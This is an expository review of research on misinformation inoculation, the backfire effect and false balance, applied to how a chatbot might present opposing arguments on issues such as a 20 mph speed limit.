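In one field test, researchers showed 90-second videos to about 5.4 million users in YouTube's advertising slots, then asked some users to identify the manipulation technique in a post written for the study. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google campaign that reached 21 million people in Germany also measured its effect by asking users directly about the technique. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der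 Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller Instagram trial with 806 users, in which treated users spotted manipulation in a headline 21 percentage points more often than the control group, and the effect lasted five months. That gain is large and unusually long-lasting, but the researchers measured it with a quiz that told users what to look for.

Wang and colleagues tested what happens without such a prompt. In four experiments with 3,832 people, participants scrolled through an imitation social media feed and partway through watched either an inoculation video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated video. The inoculation video reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one experiment, where researchers had written every post and emotional language was the only manipulation technique in the feed (d = 0.16). It didn't reduce sharing when the feed contained real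 posts or other kinds of manipulation. These results suggest that people often fail to use the lesson when nobody asks them to. They don't show that the video taught people nothing, because sharing isn't the same as believing and the real posts were emotional without necessarily being misleading.

### Better judgement or general doubt

A prebunk could lower belief in false headlines by making people better at telling true headlines from false ones, which is called discernment, or by making them doubt all headlines. Researchers distinguish these effects using signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence.

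Suppose someone reads 100 true headlines and 100 false ones and says which they believe. Believing a true headline is a hit, and believing a false one is a false alarm. A standard measure of discernment is d′ (a different measure from the effect size d):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25.

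| | True headlines believed (hits) | False headlines believed (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before prebunking | 80 | 40 | 1.1 |
| After, with better discernment | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |
| After, with more general doubt | 60 | 20 | 1.1 |

Belief in false headlines halves in both of the lower rows, but in the last row the person also rejects 20 more true headlines and makes as many mistakes overall as before. In a study that used only false headlines, both outcomes would look equally successful.

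In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied this method to five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach misinformation techniques. In one experiment, players of *Bad News* rated false headlines as less reliable for up to 13 weeks. The original researchers had shown them 18 false headlines and three true ones, but left the true ones out of the main analysis. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included the true headlines, they found that players had become more doubtful of those as well and were no better at telling true from false. Across the five studies, they found the same pattern whenever the true and false items were comparable, and more doubt when the headlines were ambiguous.

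Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical or more credulous overall. Stafford notes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the reanalysis was done by proponents of inoculation, using their own experiments.

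The larger analysis is probably the better guide to the average effect. Three true headlines are too few to measure discernment precisely, and in another of the reanalysed experiments discernment rose slightly, though not significantly. But the conflict of interest remains a concern, and some of the treatments included in the average could still mainly produce doubt.

Other meta-analyses do little to answer this question. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a preprint, covers 40 studies published from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 participants, but it measures only how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it, not whether they believe accurate content. A widely cited meta-analysis from 2023 did cover discernment, but Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about its methods in *Concerns Regarding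 the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. Two weeks earlier, in *Correction*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had amended their description of the meta-analysis, including the statement that they had used only randomized trials.

### How long protection lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 people for about a month. One used a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, followed by a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. People who saw only the petition lowered their estimate of how many scientists agree from 84% to 80%. People who read the text first raised theirs from 85% to 92%, so the text must have informed them directly as well as protecting them.

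The table gives effect sizes (d) compared with a control group. Boosters came about nine days after the first treatment. Outcomes differ between rows, so the table shows how each treatment's effect faded but not which treatment worked best.

| Treatment | Immediately | After 29 days | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | Not significant | Not significant |
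| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The text's effect had fallen to 0.38 after eight days. The game's had fallen to 0.24 after nine days and was no longer statistically significant. This rapid early loss is hard to reconcile with McGuire's idea that protection first needs time to grow. It looks more like ordinary forgetting, and how much people remembered of the treatment was the best predictor of how well they resisted persuasion.

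The video boosters support the same explanation. The effect was 0.44 with a reminder of how to spot emotional language, 0.26 with a reminder that misinformation is dangerous, and 0.23 with no booster. A reader may therefore need to remember the reply to a false claim, and a general warning to be careful may add little. The booster results are less certain for the text and the game. The text booster's gain over a single reading could be due to chance, and unexpected dropout left the game study smaller than planned, according to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

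### Trials with AI

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can adapt its rebuttal to what a person says. *Conversational Inoculation to enhance resistance to misinformation* reports a trial in which 61 people prepared for attacks on their views about health and the environment. They resisted better after talking to a chatbot than after no preparation. Talking to the chatbot also worked better than reading a text or writing an essay, but only after the researchers adjusted for how easily each person was swayed to begin with. Because the trial was small and this second result depends on the adjustment, it needs to be replicated before developers rely on it.

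Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used AI to write prebunks against false election claims, and presented them to US voters either as articles or as chatbot conversations. They enrolled 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election and followed up with 4,385 of them afterwards. Comparing the two formats can help separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the text, which matters because articles are easier to check for errors.

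Warning people about AI itself has been less promising. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, some of whom received an inoculation against AI-generated information before reading a misleading article. The inoculation lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A standard line such as "AI can make mistakes" could have the same weakness, since it doesn't identify which claim is wrong or why.

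### When protection helps and when it closes a reader's mind

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about the 20 mph limit, and the chatbot adds, "You may hear that the limit would double your journey time. It wouldn't, because you spend much of a trip through town at junctions and in queues." A week later, a leaflet arrives in which angry drivers say their journey times have doubled. The resident remembers the reply and is less likely to believe the leaflet, which is a good result because the claim is false.

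Now suppose the AI writes, "Some people say drivers will ignore the new signs, but the police can fine anyone who does." At a public meeting, a traffic engineer later presents measurements from a neighbouring town, where new signs cut average speeds by only 1 mph and raised crossings cut them by 6 mph. This is a good reason to spend the money on crossings instead, but the resident thinks, "I've heard that one," and stops listening. The resident has read only the AI's weak version of the argument, and so feels ready to dismiss the engineer's point without having considered it.

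The process could be the same in both cases, because inoculation doesn't depend on the protected belief being true. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which is no longer standard advice where the disease is rare. His refutational defence worked best against strong versions of the objections it had rebutted. This resistance helps readers when the strong version is misleading, but harms them when it is the first serious case they have heard. If umbrella protection is real, rebutting one weak objection could also make readers less open to better ones that the AI never mentioned.

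The effect may be smaller on the questions people usually bring to a chatbot. McGuire warned that his results might not carry over from truisms to controversial beliefs, because people who already know that others disagree have less need of a shock to start defending themselves. Most residents, for example, know that speed limits are disputed. Truisms have also become harder to find. In a pilot test by Fransen and colleagues, none of McGuire's original truisms reached the intended average rating of 13 out of 15, and 188 people later dropped out of the main study because they rated at least one of its two beliefs below 10.

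An AI can reduce the risk by stating an objection as its best-informed supporters would and rebutting only the part that the evidence contradicts. In the example, it could say that fines may deter some drivers but signs alone often change speeds little. When it corrects a falsehood, it should probably also give evidence for the true claim, since McGuire's students resisted new objections only when they had both a rebuttal and supporting evidence. Deliberately choosing a weak version of an opponent's case is manipulative, but a model that summarizes carelessly could unintentionally have the same effect on readers.

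The AI trials measured outcomes such as resistance to a later attack, belief in false election claims and trust in AI-generated information. They did not test the ordinary case, in which someone asks about a disputed matter, reads an answer with several views and later encounters the full argument for one of them. To test this, researchers could randomly assign residents to read the objection about signs in its weak form, in its strong form or not at all. Two weeks later, half of each group would hear the engineer's evidence and the other half would read the misleading leaflet. If reading the weak version made residents less responsive to both the evidence and the leaflet, it would have made them harder to persuade without improving their judgement.

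## Whether opposing arguments harden people's views

Inoculation can make people resist an argument they meet later. An opposing argument could also make people surer of their own view as soon as they read it. If that were common, a chatbot that set out both sides of the speed-limit question would push supporters and opponents further apart. Researchers reported striking examples of this effect in 1979 and 2010, but in larger and better-controlled experiments since then, people's views have mostly moved a little towards the information they read, or not moved at all.

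### Four reactions that people call backfire

Suppose a driver rates his support for a 20 mph limit at 30 out of 100. A chatbot then tells him that injuries fell in a neighbouring town after it introduced a similar limit. He could react in four ways that people often treat as the same.

- Backfire: his support falls to 25, although the information favours the lower limit.
- Biased assimilation: he picks holes in the injury figures but accepts an equally good survey about longer journeys without checking it.
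- Reactance: he feels that the AI is telling him what to think, gets annoyed and starts looking for objections.
- No change: he reads the figures and stays at 30.

Only the first of these is hardening, because the driver could rate the evidence unfairly or feel irritated and still end up at 32. With a balanced answer, hardening means that supporters become more supportive and opponents more opposed after reading the same text.

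### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested how people respond to evidence on both sides of an issue. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. The students rated the studies and reported how much their own views had changed, on scales from −8 to 8.

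Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and presented both sets of results side by side in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020).

| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
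| Quality of the study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

The first two rows show biased assimilation, which is well established. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that it happens partly because people spend longer on arguments they disagree with, try harder to refute them and then judge them weaker.

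The last row, which looks like hardening, records how people said their own views had changed. A student who has just spent an hour criticizing the other side's study may well say that the exercise strengthened his view, even if he would answer a question about the death penalty the same way as before. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in reported change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's actual attitudes before and after has found polarization in the group averages. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that some individuals became more extreme, and in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* they called this a real but infrequent result of reading mixed evidence.

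The experiment also had no control group. All 48 students read the same two studies, so nobody could tell what their views would have been without that evidence or with different evidence.

### Corrections about Iraq

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) popularized the word "backfire" in *When Corrections Fail*. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students a mock news report of a speech in which President Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students received a version that also included a correction, the official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had held such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among everyone else, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

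This experiment did use random assignment, but only 33 of the students were conservatives, so a handful of people produced the difference. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simplified version the next spring, the correction made conservatives more accurate. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire. Among 60 conservatives, 67% of those who read the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who did not. A third correction, of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, worked on centrists and conservatives but did not significantly change liberals' views in either direction.

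Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue against unwelcome facts and, in doing so, think of more reasons for their own view than they had before. Their own results showed that this didn't happen reliably.

### Larger tests

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues on which backfire seemed most likely and found no correction that caused it. Poynter (2016) reported on an earlier version of the study, which covered 36 issues and found backfire on one, the Iraq weapons claim, where the result depended on how the researchers phrased the item.

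Measurement error may explain many of the earlier cases. Someone who rates a claim 6 out of 10 today might rate it 7 in three weeks for no particular reason. If they read a correction in between, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the correction backfired. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues asked 920 people in two experiments to rate 21 false claims, such as that Marmite is mostly meat. Some then read corrections, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

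No claim gained more belief among people who read the correction than among those who didn't. The less consistently people rated a claim without a correction, the more often correcting it appeared to backfire (correlations of −.61 and −.73 in the two experiments). Contrary to the usual explanation, the backfire rate did not depend on how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they had believed it. In an earlier review, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures. Nyhan and Reifler also used one question per claim.

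Brendan Nyhan similarly wrote in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that later research and media coverage had exaggerated the backfire effect, and that corrections usually make people at least modestly more accurate. He argued that false beliefs last because the benefit of a correction fades and because politicians and the media keep repeating the false claims people like to believe.

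Corrections can still achieve very little. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 205 effects from experiments with 60,861 people in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), and found no statistically significant benefit on average. Corrections did worse on health and on politically polarized issues, and better when they were detailed and when people probably already knew both sides. Refutation texts in science teaching have much more encouraging results, perhaps because few pupils have a stake in a misconception about physics. But a weak average effect mostly suggests that readers keep their existing views, which is a reason to explain the correction better, not to omit it.

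### How opponents can move together

If people on both sides read the same evidence and neither side backfires, they may move in parallel. A little probability theory shows how this can happen even when they start far apart. A person's belief after seeing evidence should be:

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that a 20 mph limit would cut injuries (odds of 4 to 1) and an opponent is 20% sure (1 to 4). They read a study that both consider twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The supporter's odds become 8 to 1, or 89%, and the opponent's become 1 to 2, or 33%. Both are now more confident in the claim, although they still disagree.

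Suppose the opponent thinks the study is poor and gives it a ratio of 1.2. He moves from 20% to 23%, which is biased assimilation but not a backfire. A ratio of 1 would leave him at 20%. The study would backfire only if he gave it a ratio below 1, treating it as evidence against its own conclusion, for instance because he thinks the council only publishes studies when it has something to hide. Some people do reason like that, but disliking the study is not enough to push the ratio below 1.

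Guess and Coppock tested whether opposing arguments harden people's views. In their version of the capital punishment experiment, nearly 700 people with clear views on the death penalty each read a randomly assigned pair of reports. Reading two reports that found deterrence, instead of two that found the opposite, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. People can change their minds about deterrence without changing their view of whether executions are wrong or deserved.

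In a second experiment, about 1,170 people watched two videos on the US minimum wage. Among people who already favoured a rise, those who saw two favourable videos raised their preferred wage by about $1.40 compared with those who saw one from each side, and those who saw two opposing videos lowered it by $1.70. Opponents of a rise moved in the same directions, but by less than half as much.

In a third experiment, a representative sample of 2,122 Americans received evidence about gun laws shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Most effects were tiny, but evidence against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by about seven percentage points among people who had favoured them. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. Subgroups defined by party, ideology or strength of views also showed no convincing backfire.

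Coppock had already argued for this pattern from 20 survey experiments in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), and later in a book, *Persuasion in Parallel*. His experiments did not tell participants which party or group held a view. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand added such cues in 2023, and messages were about as persuasive when people learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed.

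### Mixed evidence is the harder case

Most of these experiments push people in one direction, while a balanced answer pushes them in both. The same arithmetic shows why that could matter. Suppose the answer describes one study that supports the lower limit and an equally good one that opposes it. Each resident gives the study that fits their view a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of its conclusion, and gives the other study only 1.2. The supporter goes from 80% to 87% and the opponent from 20% to 13%. Each study on its own moves both residents toward its conclusion, so neither backfires, but the gap between the residents still grows from 60 points to 74. Biased assimilation is therefore a better reason than backfire to worry about balanced answers.

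The direct evidence doesn't show that opposing arguments harden people's views on average. Guess and Coppock had some participants read one report on each side of whether capital punishment deters crime, while others read two inconclusive reports. They estimated that belief in deterrence was about 0.3 points higher after the mixed reports than after the inconclusive ones, among both supporters and opponents of capital punishment, though the difference among supporters could be chance. If mixed evidence hardened people's views, opponents' belief in deterrence should have fallen.

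In one of the four groups that saw minimum wage videos from both sides, preferred wages were much more spread out than among people who watched neutral videos, with a standard deviation of $4.28 instead of $2.77. Some viewers may have hardened their views. Everyone may instead have moved in the expected direction, with some moving much further than others. The experiment's results don't show which happened.

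In 2006, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave Stony Brook students heated arguments from both sides on gun control and affirmative action. They reported that many of the students who started with strong views ended up with stronger ones. Defenders of this finding say later experiments failed to repeat it because they used issues that people didn't care about enough.

### When an AI writes the opposing argument

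Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, answered that objection by asking people to name the political issue they cared about most. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments about each person's position. In the first two experiments, people read four short arguments, which were either all for their position, all against it, or two of each. The mixed set is the closest this research comes to a balanced AI answer on an issue the reader cares deeply about.

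On average, reading mixed arguments did not harden people's views. In the first experiment, with 1,782 people, it made no difference to how strongly they held their position. It lowered certainty only among those told to focus on what the statements meant to them given their existing beliefs, who were 0.88 points less certain on a 101-point scale than people who had read only arguments that supported their side. In the second experiment, certainty was again slightly lower for some readers. As the theory of biased assimilation predicts, people spent longer on the arguments they disliked and disparaged them more often, but this didn't make their views more extreme.

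The first experiment left almost no room to detect hardening, because average certainty was already 97 out of 100 before participants read anything. Velez and Liu later built two measures with more room, one of people's willingness to defend their position in public and one of their willingness to make sacrifices for it, but they didn't use these to retest the mixed arguments.

The researchers compared styles of opposition. In the third experiment, a paragraph of firm but civil disagreement weakened people's attitudes by half a point on a seven-point scale. In the fourth and fifth, the researchers told the model to attack what the person had written. For example, someone who wanted free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. The table gives the change in scale points compared with people who read an unrelated text.

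| Argument | Willingness to defend the position | Willingness to bear costs for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, fourth experiment | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Hostile, fifth experiment | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| Civil, fifth experiment | −0.22 | +0.09 (not significant) |

Hostility seems to harden people's views a little, although the effect on one of the two measures did not replicate. People who feel insulted may also become more willing to speak up without becoming more certain that they are right. Participants learned only at the end that an AI had written the arguments, so the experiments don't show how people react to abuse or disagreement when they know it comes from a chatbot.

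Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, suggest that backfire may be less rare when people talk to a chatbot. Their 336 participants discussed US defence spending with a bot that argued for less, a bot that argued for more or a neutral one. About a third of conservatives (12 of 35) moved towards higher spending after talking to the bot that wanted cuts. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral bot, and chance could easily explain a difference of three people. Also, according to the paper's description of the conversations, eight of those 12 chose a lower figure for defence while wanting more money for things such as infrastructure.

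The claim about liberals is weaker still. Wise and colleagues write that over half of liberals resisted the bot that argued for more spending, but 52% didn't change their answer. Another 11% moved towards lower spending, compared with 13% of those who used the neutral bot. On average, participants moved in the direction that each persuasive bot argued for.

### Irritation at being pushed

Reactance is one plausible reason why a hostile argument works differently from a civil one. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that language that threatens people's freedom to choose, such as "you must" or "there is no excuse", increases reactance (r = .20, d ≈ 0.4). Angrier people were also less persuaded (r = −.23), though part of this correlation may arise because people who already reject a message have more reason to be angry with it. People can also be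 less persuaded by a message without moving further away from its position.

An answer that sets out several views and leaves the choice to the reader should irritate readers less than a lecture. An experiment on vaccination supports this but also found a drawback. In *Responses to Position-Disconfirming Meta-Advice* (2026), Americans who were for or against advising other people to get vaccinated all read advice that went against their position. Some also read a second piece of unwelcome advice, while others also read advice they agreed with.

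People who got one of each felt less reactance, which made them respond better to the unwelcome advice. But they also had a weaker sense that other people approved of it, which made them respond worse. A balanced answer could have both effects on a resident who opposes the lower limit. The case for 20 mph might annoy him less than it would on its own, but he might also be less aware that most of his neighbours support the limit, if they do. A weighted answer could avoid the second problem on factual questions by including how many experts accept a claim.

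### A month of the other side on Twitter

The best evidence that opposing views can harden people's own views comes from outside the survey experiments. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, recruited Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly. They paid a randomly chosen group to spend a month following an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change could be due to chance.

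Unlike the 1979 experiment, this study had a control group and measured attitudes before and after. It also ran for a month, much longer than a single survey session. But it is a limited guide to AI answers because posts from the other party's politicians include slogans, taunts and reminders of party divisions as well as arguments. The experiment can't separate the effect of the opposing views from the effect of this other material.

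Later field experiments have mostly not found this hardening. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party but had no detectable effect on their political opinions. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN during September 2020, and some of the viewers' attitudes became more moderate. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut like-minded content in about 23,000 Facebook users' feeds by roughly a third for three months and found no measurable change in polarization. Bail's result may still be right for Twitter in 2017, but it doesn't seem typical of what happens when people see more of the other side.

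### Which readers an AI answer might harden

A civil summary of an opposing view is unlikely to harden most readers' positions. More often, it will have no effect or make them slightly less sure. This is fairly well supported for factual corrections, which large experiments have tested across many issues. It is less certain for balanced answers, because few experiments have tested mixed arguments and the best of them used scales that left little room to measure hardening. Whether groups drift apart over a longer conversation with an AI is a separate question.

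No one can say what share of readers harden their views, either, because researchers never see what the same person would have thought without reading the answer. A few residents could become more opposed to the lower limit even while the average moves the other way. If a developer notices that 10% of users moved away from the evidence, the developer needs a control group to find out whether 10% would have moved anyway.

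An opposing argument is most likely to harden people's views when they care deeply about the issue and the argument treats them with contempt. Chatbots rarely write contemptuously unprompted, but an AI that tries to represent a view faithfully could repeat the hostility of the people who hold it. For example, "Campaigners say that drivers who oppose the limit care more about two minutes than about children's lives" is a fair report of what some campaigners say, but it may harden a driver's view for reasons unrelated to road safety. The AI could present the same argument without the insult by writing "Campaigners think that fewer serious injuries are worth a two-minute delay."

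Who makes an argument could also affect people's reactions to it. Bail's experiment suggests that Republicans may react badly to a stream of messages from prominent liberals, though Tappin and his colleagues found that party cues made little difference to how people responded to single messages. If the reader hasn't asked who supports an argument, attributing it to a rival party's politicians adds a risk for little benefit.

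Fear of hardening users' views is therefore a poor reason for an AI to leave out opposing arguments. Users can dislike an answer that includes views they reject without becoming more committed to their own, though developers may still be tempted to leave those views out to avoid displeasing them.

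## Equal space, order and number of voices

An AI that includes opposing arguments has to choose how much space each view gets, which view comes first, and whether one narrator or several characters present them. These choices can change what readers believe even when every sentence is true. The evidence is strongest for space. When an answer gives a few dissenting experts as much room as the majority, readers think the experts disagree more than they do. Order has less predictable effects, and research on answers with several AI voices has barely begun.

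### Equal space makes experts seem divided

False balance worried journalists long before chatbots existed, because many of them learn to quote an expert from each side. For example, after President Trump warned in September 2025 about taking paracetamol during pregnancy, news reports presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid, according to the medical review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*.

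*Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes several early experiments on whole newspaper articles. Dixon, Clarke and colleagues used articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Participants who read a balanced version thought experts were more divided and less certain than participants who read only the dominant view did. Two other teams had mixed results. In one team's study, reports of research with opposite findings lowered readers' sense of scientific certainty, but comments from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. In the other team's study, conflicting articles made one issue seem less certain and another seem more certain.

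Readers in these experiments had no other information about what experts think. If an article quotes one expert on each side and says nothing more, readers can reasonably guess that experts are divided. Koehler therefore told all his participants exactly how many experts held each view.

In three versions of Koehler's first study, people saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews, and then estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Their estimates for well-reviewed and mediocre films were closer together than those of people who saw only the counts, with a d of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in the three versions. The effect was largest when people had to rate each excerpt, which required them to read it. The change in points was small. In the first version, the excerpts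 lowered the average estimate for well-reviewed films from 90.0 to 88.4 and hardly changed the estimate for mediocre ones.

The excerpts had a much larger effect on people's general impression of the critics. When Koehler asked in the third version how much the critics had agreed, the two groups' answers differed by a d of about 1.1. Some of that difference was reasonable, since these participants had just read ten pairs of reviews that he had picked because they clashed, and he asked them to answer from the reviews they had seen.

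His second study was closer to a policy question. It used the views of a panel of leading US economists. For example, 93% of them agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars, while 2% disagreed. All 393 participants saw percentages like these for one of four statements, and some also read a short comment from an economist on each side. For the two statements that most economists supported, the comments made people think there was less agreement and made them less likely to say there was enough to guide government policy. For the two statements that divided the economists, the comments made little difference.

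The comments may have distorted people's numerical estimates less than their impressions. Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, and this was the only question on which the comments did not significantly shrink the difference between people's answers about issues with expert consensus and issues that divided experts. Readers could apparently remember "93%" and still feel that the experts disagreed.

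Koehler suggested several reasons. People may give too much weight to a comment that a journalist chose because it was unusual. Two opposing comments may also make them picture two camps, which pulls their estimate towards an even split. Seeing any conflict at all may also lower their confidence. His experiments could not separate these explanations.

### When 97 of 100 experts agree

Suppose 97 of 100 road-safety researchers agree that a 20 mph limit would reduce serious injuries, and three disagree. A chatbot gives each view one paragraph and reports both accurately. A resident who reads only those paragraphs can't tell that the split is 97 to 3, and could easily guess that it is about even.

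Now suppose the chatbot also gives the count. The resident relies mainly on this figure, but the equal paragraphs still get a fifth of the weight:

Estimate = 0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 50 ≈ 88

The one-fifth is only an illustration, but Koehler found this kind of error. With an estimate of 88 instead of 97, the resident now believes that 12 researchers disagree, four times the true number. Koehler also asked people how likely it was that two randomly chosen experts would share an opinion. The answer is 94% (0.97² + 0.03²) with the true split and 79% (0.88² + 0.12²) with the resident's.

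Real misperceptions can be larger. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, while the public estimates around 57–67%. News coverage is one possible cause, and another, according to the paper, is lobbyists and political operatives who appear to have relevant expertise but rarely do.

The speed-limit question is partly a value judgement about whether safer streets are worth longer journeys. Equal space could mislead residents about their neighbours' views on this, even though there is no balance of expert opinion to misrepresent. If a survey found that 80% of the town would accept the delay, residents who read two paragraphs of equal length might wrongly assume that the town was evenly divided. The AI can report the survey as a fact about public opinion without treating it as a reason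 to agree.

Expert counts can also mix facts with values. In Koehler's materials, 86% of the economists agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times increases the supply of rides and makes consumers better off. The comment from the other side began, "Efficiency is NOT the same as welfare!" Its author thought the policy was probably good but would leave some people worse off. This was at least partly a disagreement about what counts as a benefit, which the 86% figure alone would hide. An AI could instead say that most economists expect higher fares to increase the supply of taxis at busy times, and leave readers to judge whether those fares are fair to people who can't afford them.

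### How well weight-of-evidence statements work

In 2005 the journalism researcher Sharon Dunwoody recommended that reporters find out which view most of the evidence and expert opinion supports and tell the audience, while still describing the other views. Adding such a weight-of-evidence statement to a balanced AI answer makes it a weighted one.

Statements about the weight of evidence or expert consensus help. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that they could reduce readers' uncertainty after coverage of conflicting claims. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views made people think there was less expert consensus, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*,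 people gave the contrarians less weight if they also read a statement emphasizing the broader consensus.

Telling people how many experts agree doesn't fully solve the problem. Koehler's participants had exact figures and still thought there was less agreement after reading one comment from each side. *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (Han, Snook and Day, 2026) reports the same effect with 307 people and a different topic. Participants all read that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Adding three comments from an expert on each side still lowered both perceived consensus and support for policies in line with that consensus.

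These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A weight-of-evidence statement improves on equal space with no statement, but the statement alone gives a more accurate impression than the statement with equal space. An AI should therefore state how researchers are split and give the minority view less space. If three researchers in 100 disagree, one sentence on what they think and why may be enough.

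The wording can probably be simple. Rode (2021) describes research in which plain text and pie charts conveyed the climate consensus better than metaphors, such as a comparison with doctors agreeing on a diagnosis. Another team's drawing of ten scientists in silhouette, nine in green and one in red, had a positive but fairly weak effect. Koehler mentions a vaccine study in which figures counteracted false balance more effectively when shown with a photograph of scientists from the majority.

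People who have just read "97%" might repeat the number without believing it, because they remember it or guess what the researchers want to hear. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses two large datasets to address this worry, and concludes that consensus messages do correct misperceptions.

An answer could also show the weight of evidence by giving the majority more speakers. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 887 people, mostly students. Participants read about a vaccine against an invented disease and then watched a mock television discussion in which a denier attacked it. The panel had either three advocates and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier. In some versions an advocate rebutted the attack. In the second and third experiments,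 some participants also read a general explanation of false balance beforehand.

The discussions made people less favourable to the vaccine. The table shows how much each remedy reduced this effect in the second and third experiments. The figures are approximate values of d, based on the test statistics that Schmid and colleagues reported.

| Remedy | Attitude to the vaccine | Intention to get it | Confidence in it |
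|---|---|---|---|
| Five advocates to one denier | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning about false balance | 0.3 and 0.1 (not significant) | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Rebuttal by an advocate | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.9 |

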